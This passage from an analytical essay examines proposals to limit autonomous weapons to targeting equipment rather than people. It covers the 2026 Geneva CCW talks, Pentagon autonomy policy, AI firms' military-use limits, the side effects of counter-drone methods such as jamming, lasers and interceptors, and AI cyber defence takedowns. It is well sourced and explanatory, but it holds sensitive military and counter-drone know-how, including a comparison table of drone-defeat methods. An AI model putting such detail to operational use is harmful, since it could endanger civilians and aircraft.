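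David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues that a ban would make military operations harder. If a human has to select each human target, the force needs a radio link that works under jamming and enough operators to handle a mass attack. An enemy that ignores the ban could attack at machine speed while the side that obeys it waits for operators to respond, and the soldiers whom the weapon is supposed to defend can die during the delay.

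The disadvantage of a ban is smaller than it first appears, because the ICRC's definition does not cover weapons that lock on to a target a human has already chosen. A pilot could select an enemy soldier through the drone's camera, lose the signal to jamming, and let the drone complete the attack. The ban would apply when the link fails before anyone selects a target, or when there are too many attackers to select one by one. Both problems arise when infantry advance on foot under heavy jamming. The countries leaving the Mine Ban Treaty fear this kind of attack, so they would probably be reluctant to accept the new ban.

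Several governments argue that existing law is enough. The rules on distinction and proportionality already apply to every weapon, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new ones. A flat ban would therefore prohibit some attacks that are lawful today. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate.

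Governments do not agree on what existing law requires. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, on 4 September 2026 Turkey accepted a text on the understanding that each "must" in it bound a state only as far as that state's own obligations went. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the same sentence may require less of it than of neighbours that are. A new treaty would at least give its members the same rule.

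### The soldiers inside the objects

The ICRC lists tanks, fighter jets and warships as military objectives by nature, and they usually have people inside. If autonomous weapons were barred from targeting people but allowed to target these objects, they could attack a tank and kill its crew but could not target the infantry walking beside it. The crew may be conscripts who never chose to serve in a vehicle, so it is hard to see why they deserve less protection than the infantry.

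The objection also weakens the ICRC's argument about surrender. A tank's crew can surrender too, or lie wounded inside after an earlier hit. The crew are then protected, but the tank remains a military object, and a weapon that identifies tanks by their shape will not detect the change. The stable status that makes an object a suitable target therefore doesn't extend to the people inside it.

Two facts weaken the objection but don't remove it. A crew can usually show that it is surrendering by abandoning its vehicle, and a weapon that passes the walk-away test will not pursue them. Infantry can't surrender this way because they have no vehicle to abandon. Similarly, IHL protects airmen who parachute from an aircraft in distress, and a weapon that targets only aircraft would not attack them. Civilians are also far less likely to be in a tank than on a street, so mistakes in targeting tanks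 kill fewer civilians than mistakes in targeting people.

The rule therefore makes sense as a way to protect civilians and people who can get clear of their equipment, but it is arbitrary as a principle about the worth of soldiers' lives. The dignity argument only partly supports the distinction between people and crewed equipment, because a machine that detects a tank has not classified anyone inside it, but the crew still die without any human having chosen them. Governments that wanted a consistent rule could allow autonomous weapons to target only uncrewed objects, such as missiles, drones and unattended sensors. They would then give up the ability to attack tanks and ships autonomously, which armies value highly, so they would be even less likely to sign.

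### What the Geneva text says

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked under the CCW on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. It had to proceed by consensus, so any participating government could block a sentence. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, did not ban targeting people. It prohibited attacks on civilians, which were already illegal, and left enemy soldiers as possible targets.

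The December text did include a limit on objects, but as a recommendation. It said states "should" confine the weapons to a defined area and "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC cites this paragraph as an earlier version of its own restriction, but the wording is looser. "Military objects" is not the usual legal term, and without the words "by nature" a government could apply it to a bus that was carrying troops that day.

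By August 2026 the draft report no longer contained the limit to military objectives by nature, and it still did not ban targeting people. The ICRC asked governments to add both. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, apparently without either. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress governments had made, though it was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The renewed call for an anti-personnel ban in December would make little sense if governments had accepted one in September. The evidence about the limit is weaker, but restoring it in the last days of the talks would have been a major reversal, and campaigners would surely have welcomed it.

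The adopted report also changed the description of the weapons. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes paragraph 25, which describes a system that "is capable of" finding and attacking a target by itself "in a way that results in loss of life". The December version left loss of life out of its main sentence and mentioned it only to clarify that a lethal system still fit the description when someone used it to damage objects or cause injury.

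Just before adoption, the group's chair rejected a reading of the new phrase that would exclude any weapon a government uses only against objects. According to the transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

On the chair's reading, a Phalanx gun falls within the description even if a navy fires it only at missiles, because it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. A jammer that can only interrupt a radio link would probably fall outside it. An interceptor drone that rams other drones is harder to classify, since it might kill a person it struck. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the life lost must be the target's or could be a bystander's. Sari argues that the formula leaves key questions unresolved and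 that "capable" could extend it to sensors that might feed information to a weapon. Turkey recorded its view that the paragraph was only descriptive.

Many delegations pointed out in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, that a broad description of autonomous weapons determines which weapons the rules cover and that the prohibitions are separate, so a weapon can fit the description without being illegal. For a denial-only limit, which would let these weapons target equipment but not people, a test based on what a weapon can do is useful because it prevents a government from avoiding scrutiny by calling a weapon anti-materiel when it could easily attack people.

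### Who wanted what in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. During the conference, it counted 98 that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. They wanted to finish negotiations within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

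A government can support a treaty on autonomous weapons without supporting a ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch (2021) listed ten participants that had asked for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons: seven Latin American countries, including Argentina and Peru, plus Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. None is a major military power. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots also want this ban, but neither has a vote.

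The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already governed the technology. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia also held up the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft mandate at about two in the morning on the last night was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

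The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and left open whether the result would be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. For a ban on targeting people, the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate matters more than the change of verb. Governments may still propose a prohibition, but the mandate no longer requires them to consider one, and any of the 128 member states can block it. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW, as the mine and cluster-munition treaties were, would avoid the veto but probably not include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

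### How the United States treats materiel targets

The United States resists a treaty, but its own rules have treated objects differently from people since November 2012. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field. Most of the exemptions from that review depend on the target. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, cites the directive's revised text of 25 January 2023.

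| System exempt from senior review | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised weapon defending a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or mass attack | May select any target except humans | May select materiel targets |
| Supervised weapon defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | No exemption | May select materiel targets |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming | May act against materiel targets | May act against materiel targets |

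The revision extended the lighter treatment to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and it replaced the exclusion of humans with a reference to materiel. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that select people. Senior officials review such weapons and may approve them, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. "Materiel" is broader than the ICRC's category because the object need not be military by nature, and it can include a boat with a crew.

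The directive still shows that a large military can apply the distinction between people and materiel as a procedure, though not that it would accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Pentagon officials found the distinction clear enough to decide which weapons need extra scrutiny, and they kept it when they rewrote the policy.

### Limits set by AI developers

Companies that supply AI models can also restrict military use through their policies and contracts. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use in January 2024 but continued to prohibit customers from using its models to develop weapons or harm people. That December it partnered with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve systems that detect and respond to drones. OpenAI said the project was meant to protect American personnel. The project was aimed at drones rather than people, but this limit came from one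 agreement and did not restrict the company's later work.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks and announced that the military could not use them to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published ruled this out only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each target. The contract may therefore permit most of what the directive permits, including attacks on people.

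Anthropic took a firmer position and clashed openly with the Pentagon. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed for national defence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep its products out of military contracts, and the company sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

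Anthropic's restriction depends on whether a human makes the decision, not on what the weapon hits. It would stop Claude from deciding on its own to destroy an unattended radar, which a denial-only limit would allow. It would let officers use Claude to help plan a strike on enemy soldiers if humans chose the targets. Because Amodei's argument was about reliability, the restriction could end when the models improve, whereas the ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from targeting people, however accurate the weapons became.

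## What do AI counter-drone systems damage besides the drone?

A denial-only limit would change less in counter-drone defence than almost anywhere else. Most counter-drone systems already aim at a machine with nobody aboard, and they can stop it without harming the pilot. But these systems still kill and injure people through falling wreckage and misidentified targets. They also disrupt aircraft navigation and other people's radio links. The damage depends on the method, what lies below, and whether the target was a hostile drone.

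### From detection to defeat

A counter-drone system first detects an object using radar, radio receivers, cameras or microphones. It then classifies the object, for example as a bird, an airliner or a particular model of drone. Next it tracks the object, predicting its path accurately enough to aim a jammer or a gun. Finally, it tries to "defeat" the drone, the industry's word for stopping it by any method.

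Counter-drone systems use AI mainly to classify and track objects. No single sensor is reliable, because a small drone can look like a bird on radar, and one flying a preset route may send no radio signal. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) therefore calls for several kinds of sensor, combined by AI-powered command-and-control software. Such software merges the readings into one track and labels it for the operator.

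AI also guides some weapons in the last seconds. The SMASH rifle sight, which the British and American armies have bought, tracks a drone by camera and releases the shot only when it predicts a hit. Merops, an American interceptor drone that Poland and Romania began deploying in late 2025, can steer itself towards a target when jamming cuts its radio link.

A person usually still approves the engagement. But the European Commission notes that defenders may have only seconds to respond to a drone at very low altitude, so the operator often has little information besides the software's label. If that label is wrong, the system can hit the wrong target even when every later step works correctly.

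### Eight ways to stop a drone

| Method | How it works | What happens to the drone | What else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jamming** | Radio noise drowns out the control link or satellite navigation | Disabled: it may hover, land, fly home or crash | Other receivers on the same frequencies |
| **False navigation signals** | Imitation satellite signals make the drone miscalculate its position | Disabled: it flies off course | Any receiver in range that accepts the signals, including those in airliners and phones |
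| **Protocol takeover** | The defender imitates the pilot's controller and sends commands | Disabled: the defender can land it intact | Very little, if the defender has picked the right drone |
| **Nets** | A launcher or another drone entangles the propellers | Captured, often intact | People below, if the drone falls without a parachute or tow line |
| **Guns and missiles** | Bullets, fragments or a direct hit break the airframe | Destroyed | People and buildings under the debris and stray rounds |
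| **Interceptor drones** | A small drone rams the target or explodes beside it | Destroyed | People and buildings under two falling aircraft |
| **Lasers** | A beam heats one spot until a part fails | Destroyed, or its camera blinded | Aircraft, eyes and satellites beyond the target |
| **Microwaves** | A strong pulse disrupts or burns out the circuits | Disabled or destroyed, sometimes many drones at once | Other electronics in the beam, including friendly drones |

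Methods that leave the drone intact, such as jamming, can reach the furthest. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. In free space, doubling the distance from a jammer cuts the power a receiver picks up from it to a quarter. But at ten kilometres, with a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt jammer is still more than ten thousand times stronger than the GPS signal it competes with. Good receivers can reject some of the interference. Hills and buildings also block it on the ground, but they don't shield an airliner overhead.

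Protocol takeover is far more selective, but it works only on drones whose control protocol the defender knows. The European Commission suggests another selective method, in which mobile network operators disconnect the SIM cards of drones that fly on their networks. Neither method works on a drone that needs no radio link, and adversaries are building more of those.

The defender also may not know what a jammed drone will do, because a drone that loses its link follows whatever its maker or pilot programmed for that event. A drone carrying explosives towards a power station might fly home, which would be a good result, or drop out of the sky, which could be terrible.

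### Falling debris

The United Arab Emirates provides the fullest evidence on debris, because Iran attacked it with drones and missiles for weeks in 2026 and its defences stopped nearly all of them. On 7 March they intercepted 119 of 121 drones, according to The National (2026). That day, debris from an interception killed a driver in Dubai, and more debris damaged the front of a tower in Dubai Marina.

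MEED's *One killed and one injured in drone attacks on the UAE* (2026) put the country's death toll at 12 by 1 April and attributed most of the deaths to debris from interceptions. The remains of a drone killed one of the 12, a Bangladeshi man on a farm in Fujairah. By then the UAE had intercepted 1,977 drones, 19 cruise missiles and 433 ballistic missiles. If "most" means seven to twelve deaths, debris killed one person for roughly every 200 to 350 interceptions.

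That rate is low, and the defenders were surely right to fire, because an intact drone would have carried its warhead to an airport or a block of flats. But the figure combines drones with ballistic missiles, which are much heavier, so we can't use it to judge how dangerous drone debris is by itself. It also leaves out injuries. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties in conflicts, lists 12 people injured by debris in one incident in Abu Dhabi on 3 April. Nukta's *UAE reports fatality after drone interception near Abu Dhabi airport* describes another case, in which debris from a single drone killed one person and injured seven.

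The problem continued after that war. In September, debris from an intercepted Houthi drone killed a Yemeni and injured two other people in Taif province, according to the Associated Press' *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026). Interceptors can also cause damage. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, a missile that a Polish jet had fired at a drone probably smashed the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki, Polish officials later said.

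### Lost navigation and radio

Interference with satellite navigation harms far more people than debris does, though usually much less seriously. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that airliners lost GPS signals 220 per cent more often in 2024 than in 2021. Much of the interference comes from armed forces trying to protect themselves from drones and missiles, but the figure covers all causes.

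Pilots who lose GPS can usually fly on with other instruments, but some airports have no alternative to it for landing. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month in 2024 because the approach there relied on GPS and interference had forced two of its aircraft to turn back. False signals can be worse than lost ones because the instruments may keep working but show the wrong position. In 2024, Israel's efforts to mislead incoming weapons also made its own residents' phones show their location as Beirut or Cairo.

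Counter-drone transmitters can also interfere directly with safety systems. On 1 March 2025, about a month after a midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport killed 67 people, several crews approaching the airport received collision warnings about aircraft that didn't exist. Senator Ted Cruz later told a hearing that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone equipment on a frequency close to the one used by collision-avoidance systems, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned them about it beforehand. A false warning can lead a pilot to climb or descend into the path of a real aircraft.

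Police jammers may also disrupt phones and other radios. In July 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, temporarily allowed police and prison agencies to transmit with approved counter-drone systems anywhere in the country. Its order, *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), waives 18 parts of the FCC's rules as far as necessary, including those on mobile phones, aviation radio and satellite links.

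CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, objected that the order contains no safeguards for lawful communications. According to DWT's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA wants police to notify, coordinate with or get approval from affected licence holders before using a jammer. It also wants a rule requiring a "stop buzzer", the term in experimental radio licences for a contact who can shut the transmitter off at once. At a minimum, it wants a monitored pilot programme first.

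The objection is sound, even though CTIA's members have a commercial interest in keeping the airwaves free of interference. None of the order's four conditions requires police to stop if they disrupt other people's calls. The government evaluates each transmitting system before approving it, which should keep out the worst equipment, but evaluators can't predict who will be making an emergency call near a particular stadium.

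### A balloon, a friendly drone and two closures

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but lifted it within hours. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had been using a counter-drone laser nearby. Aerospace News identified it as a 20-kilowatt LOCUST, which the Defense Department had lent to CBP. The FAA feared that the laser could endanger air traffic, according to the German broadcaster DW, and officials had planned to discuss that risk at a meeting on 20 February.

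Reports conflict on what the laser hit. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) quoted an official who said that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a metallic party balloon. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the laser hit nothing. In either case, the airspace closure did more harm than the laser. Airlines cancelled flights, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

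Two weeks later, the military used a laser near the border against a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to CBP. The military hadn't recognised the drone, although the two agencies were supposed to be defending the border together. The FAA closed more airspace, but commercial flights continued this time. In March, the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). It would have been better to test them before using them beside a city of nearly 700,000 people.

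The military has continued to use lasers. Corpi (2026) reported in *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* that an Army laser stopped three drones in the Rio Grande Valley in late August. CBS News (2026) reported in *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* that the count had reached 11 in less than two weeks. The Space Force is also getting lasers for its launch site in Florida (Altman, 2026, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*).

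Authorities can make identification easier by keeping lawful drones away. In October the US government restricted drone flights below 400 feet within 1.15 miles of the Mexican border. *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* (Gallegos, 2026) covers the effect on local operators. Closing a zone leaves fewer lawful drones to hit, but it burdens people who were flying legally. The European Commission prefers to identify lawful drones, and plans to extend registration and remote identification to those above 100 grams.

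In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* mistakenly fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea. The Reaper survived only because both missiles failed. In December 2024 a Russian air-defence unit fired at Ukrainian drones near Grozny while an Azerbaijan Airlines jet was trying to land there. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the jet. The badly damaged jet crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

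### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

Canning's precedents for machines that attack only weapons include the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, both of which have killed people nobody meant to attack. They are much larger than a typical counter-drone system, but they work through the same steps, and investigators examined what the machine and the crew each did.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code.

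The crew got both facts wrong. One operator reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still set to receive signals from the airfield the airliner had left. Others reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The airliner didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain authorised two missiles. Aegis was not in its automatic mode, so people made the decision, within minutes and under great stress. The display made altitude harder to check, because the large screens didn't show it and the crew had to read it from a small panel.

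On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic identification request and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry blamed a combination of failures, including overly broad classification criteria and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

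On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew was told to bring its launchers to "ready" but received no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired at the false target by itself, and the interceptors homed in on the F/A-18.

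In 1988 people misread correct data from the machine, and in 2003 they either trusted a machine that was wrong or failed to stop it. Requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado, because people approved both shots. A denial-only limit would not have saved them either, because it allows attacks on objects, and the system or its crew had identified each target as a military aircraft or a missile.

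The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that the Patriots had many chances to make mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very small error rate can produce more false targets than real ones. Peacetime drone defence has the same problem, because most drones over a city belong to hobbyists and businesses.

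### Over a city in peacetime and in war

The UAE fired missiles over its own cities because not firing would have been worse. International humanitarian law permits this within limits. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence "in offence or in defence", so shooting down a drone counts as an attack. The defender must take feasible precautions and may not fire if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A defender can nearly always justify firing at an armed drone heading for an airport.

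In peacetime, the drone over the stadium may be filming the match, in which case letting it go may be the least harmful choice. Stopping it also involves more legal steps than in wartime. In the United States, jamming or shooting at a drone could break federal laws on communications, computer misuse and the destruction of aircraft. Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments relief from some of these laws in 2018. The Defense and Energy departments have their own powers.

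The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended similar authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) sets out the conditions in the rule that took effect on 1 July. Officers must complete a two-week residential course before they may disable, seize or destroy a drone, and prison staff must complete a shorter one. They must also identify a credible threat, respond proportionately, and report any unintended consequences within 48 hours. Only 61 officers from 46 agencies had trained at the FBI's centre when the rule took effect. The government had recorded more than 600 drone incursions around American World Cup venues by 20 June, according to ASIS's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

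The rule also tries to prevent another incident like the one in El Paso. Police must coordinate with the FAA before an operation and notify air traffic control within five minutes of switching the system on, or as soon as practicable. Knowingly skipping these steps can bring a fine of up to $100,000, according to Crowell's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). The advance coordination matters more than the five-minute call, because an airliner on final approach covers about 20 kilometres in five minutes.

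The authority to jam is less secure. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids wilful interference with licensed radio communications, and the SAFER SKIES Act did not exempt police from it. FCC staff decided that police in the programme share the federal government's immunity. CTIA replies that this immunity covers only agents of the federal government, and that police under the rule act independently. The FCC's temporary radio permission also expires in late December 2026 unless the agency replaces it.

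Europe has no equivalent single authority. The European Commission treats the response to a drone as each member state's responsibility, and its own plans mainly cover testing, coordination and voluntary performance standards. It also wants the EU's aviation safety agency to write criteria to keep counter-drone equipment from endangering aircraft.

Germany has changed its law several times in a year. *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (Wacket and Knolle, 2026) reported that state police remain mainly responsible for drones but often lack the equipment. In April, Brandenburg's *Gesetz zum Schutz vor unbemannten Fahrzeugsystemen* (2026) gave the state's police a specific power to use technical means against drones, and in July the Bundestag widened the federal police's powers.

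The larger change concerns the armed forces. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), which the Bundestag adopted unchanged on 26 February 2026, lets soldiers assisting civilian authorities use weapons or other countermeasures against uncrewed aircraft. They may do so only to prevent an especially serious accident. Under the law's existing proportionality rule, they must also choose the measure likely to do the least harm to individuals and the public.

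In 2006, Germany's constitutional court had struck down a provision that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground violated the passengers' dignity. The new power avoids this objection because a drone has nobody aboard. Soldiers therefore have to be sure that the target is a drone before they fire, and in a crowded sky they may have to rely on the software's label alone.

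## How far may an AI cyber defender go against an attacker's machines?

Cyberattacks often come from computers that the attacker has taken over, such as a dentist's or a university's. Whether a cyber defender may take an action therefore depends on who owns the machine as well as on what the action does. *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action*, from the US policy institute Aspen Digital, classes measures inside the defender's network as defence and measures outside it as offence.

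| Whose machine? | Typical steps | Who can authorise them in the US | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The defender's own** | Block traffic, isolate a computer, set up a decoy | The network's owner | Interrupting the owner's own work |
| **A third party's** | Seize a domain, clean an infected computer | The machine's owner or a court | Cutting off innocent users |
| **The attacker's** | Disable a server, erase its data | The government | Hitting the wrong machine, or provoking retaliation |

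### On the defender's own network

An AI defender can already do a lot on its owner's network. It can block traffic from a suspicious address, or isolate an infected laptop so the intruder can't reach other machines. It can also run a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks valuable but has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is probably an intruder.

According to *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026), US law gives defenders wide latitude, but a single tool can cross the legal boundary. The paper's example is a canary token, a hidden tripwire that reports when someone opens a file. The token is lawful on the defender's network, but it may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if the intruder copies the file and the token keeps reporting from the intruder's computer. The CFAA, the main US anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation.

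Defensive steps inside the owner's network can still hurt people. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. The cause was an error in trusted defensive software, with no attacker or AI decision involved. A denial-only limit would not prevent such an accident. The owner has to decide in advance which machines the AI may isolate without asking, and a hospital's drug-dispensing system should probably not be among them.

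### Cleaning other people's computers

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email servers, and left behind web shells. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder send commands to a server over the internet. Many server owners removed the web shells, but hundreds were still on American servers at the end of March.

In April the FBI removed many of the remaining web shells with a court's permission. *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021), from the law firm Hunton, explains that agents copied the shells and sent a command through them designed to make each server delete only the shell. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* points out that the FBI did this without telling the servers' owners or getting their consent.

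This was almost pure capability denial, because the FBI destroyed the attacker's tool and left the rest of the victim's computer alone. It was also incomplete, and the Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch the software and expel the hackers. The weakest part was the lack of notice, because if the command had damaged an email server, its owner would not have known why.

In 2024 the US government cleaned routers that Russian military intelligence had turned into a spying network. Agents used the intruders' malware to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files, and changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. The Justice Department made the firewall changes reversible so that owners could regain full control. A later operation against the same Russian service changed thousands of home and office routers without their owners' prior knowledge,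 according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*.

In November 2026, US authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized related domain names. They blamed the malware for attacks on at least 44 American victims involving ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

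An AI system could do much of the repetitive work in such an operation, such as matching each router to a command that engineers have tested on that model. But it could also repeat a mistake on thousands of routers before anyone noticed, so making reversible changes, and trying them on a small batch first, is more important when software cleans the routers than when a person does.

### What happened to No-IP's customers

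A large botnet, a network of infected devices that a criminal controls remotely, has too many machines to clean one at a time, so investigators usually go after the servers that issue the commands. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected more than three million devices. The Justice Department's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* (2026) attributes more than 316,000 attack commands to the four, over 200,000 of them to Aisuru. The attacks flooded victims with traffic until their services failed.

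American investigators seized servers and domains registered in the United States (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Such a seizure stops the malware from receiving instructions, at least until the criminals set up new servers, but it does not remove the malware from infected webcams.

Some botnets have no central server. Computers infected with Sality, which dates from 2003, pass commands directly to one another. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, CrowdStrike worked with the authorities to redirect that traffic to machines the defenders controlled, a technique called sinkholing.

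Sinkholing can go badly wrong when criminals and legitimate users share a service. On 30 June 2014, Microsoft obtained a US court order giving it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP. No-IP let customers give a fixed name to a device whose internet address kept changing, such as a home security camera. Criminals used the same service to keep in touch with infected computers. Microsoft said they had used it to infect and steal data from more than 7.4 million Windows users (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*).

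Microsoft wanted to stop about 18,400 hostnames, the names that customers create under a domain. It took over the entire domains those hostnames belonged to, planning to block malicious traffic and pass the rest along. But its systems couldn't handle the volume, a No-IP manager told Krebs on Security (2014), and legitimate customers went offline too. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that the takeover disrupted nearly five million hostnames and 1.8 million customer websites and devices.

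That is roughly 270 hostnames offline for every one Microsoft was targeting. No-IP also said it could find only a little over 2,000 of the targeted names still active, which would raise the ratio to about 2,500 to one. These are No-IP's figures, and it had reason to stress the damage, but Microsoft apologised to the customers and accepted in a settlement that No-IP's owner had not knowingly taken part in the abuse. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, and the last users were back online after nearly a week.

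EFF, a digital rights group that strongly criticised the seizure, acknowledged that it brought down two large botnets. But Microsoft gave No-IP no warning, and No-IP could have switched off the malicious hostnames one by one.

Microsoft aimed only at tools, so a denial-only limit would have allowed everything it did. The harm came from choosing a target much bigger than the tool. An AI defender needs a separate rule to act on the smallest unit that will stop the attack, which in this case was a hostname rather than a domain. It should also estimate how many other people depend on that unit and have a tested way to undo the action within minutes.

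### Machines with two users

Raghavan and colleagues explain that attackers routinely work through hacked company servers, university networks and personal devices. Rented cloud computers create a similar problem because an operation against one customer can disrupt others sharing the same physical machine.

The defender needs more information as the response becomes more severe. It needs to recognise hostile traffic to block an attack at its own firewall. It should know what else the computer sending that traffic does before disabling it. Somebody has to know who the attacker is before the attacker can be penalised, and finding out can take months, since some criminal groups work for governments and some government hackers commit crimes on the side. Capability denial avoids much of this uncertainty, but only when it is limited to the less severe responses.

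Acting without the missing information could kill someone. In September 2020 ransomware disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors later concluded that they couldn't prove the delay had killed her. A defender that passes the walk-away test could still cause the same kind of delay by shutting down a hospital server that criminals were using to relay attacks. It could also stop a cooling pump in a chemical plant by disabling the wrong controller.

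### When does disabling a computer count as an attack?

In wartime, the rules on choosing targets and limiting civilian harm apply mainly to "attacks", or acts of violence. Lawyers broadly agree that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or physically damage objects. This includes indirect injuries, such as those caused when a power cut stops hospital equipment. Lawyers disagree about whether an operation that only stops a computer from working is an attack.

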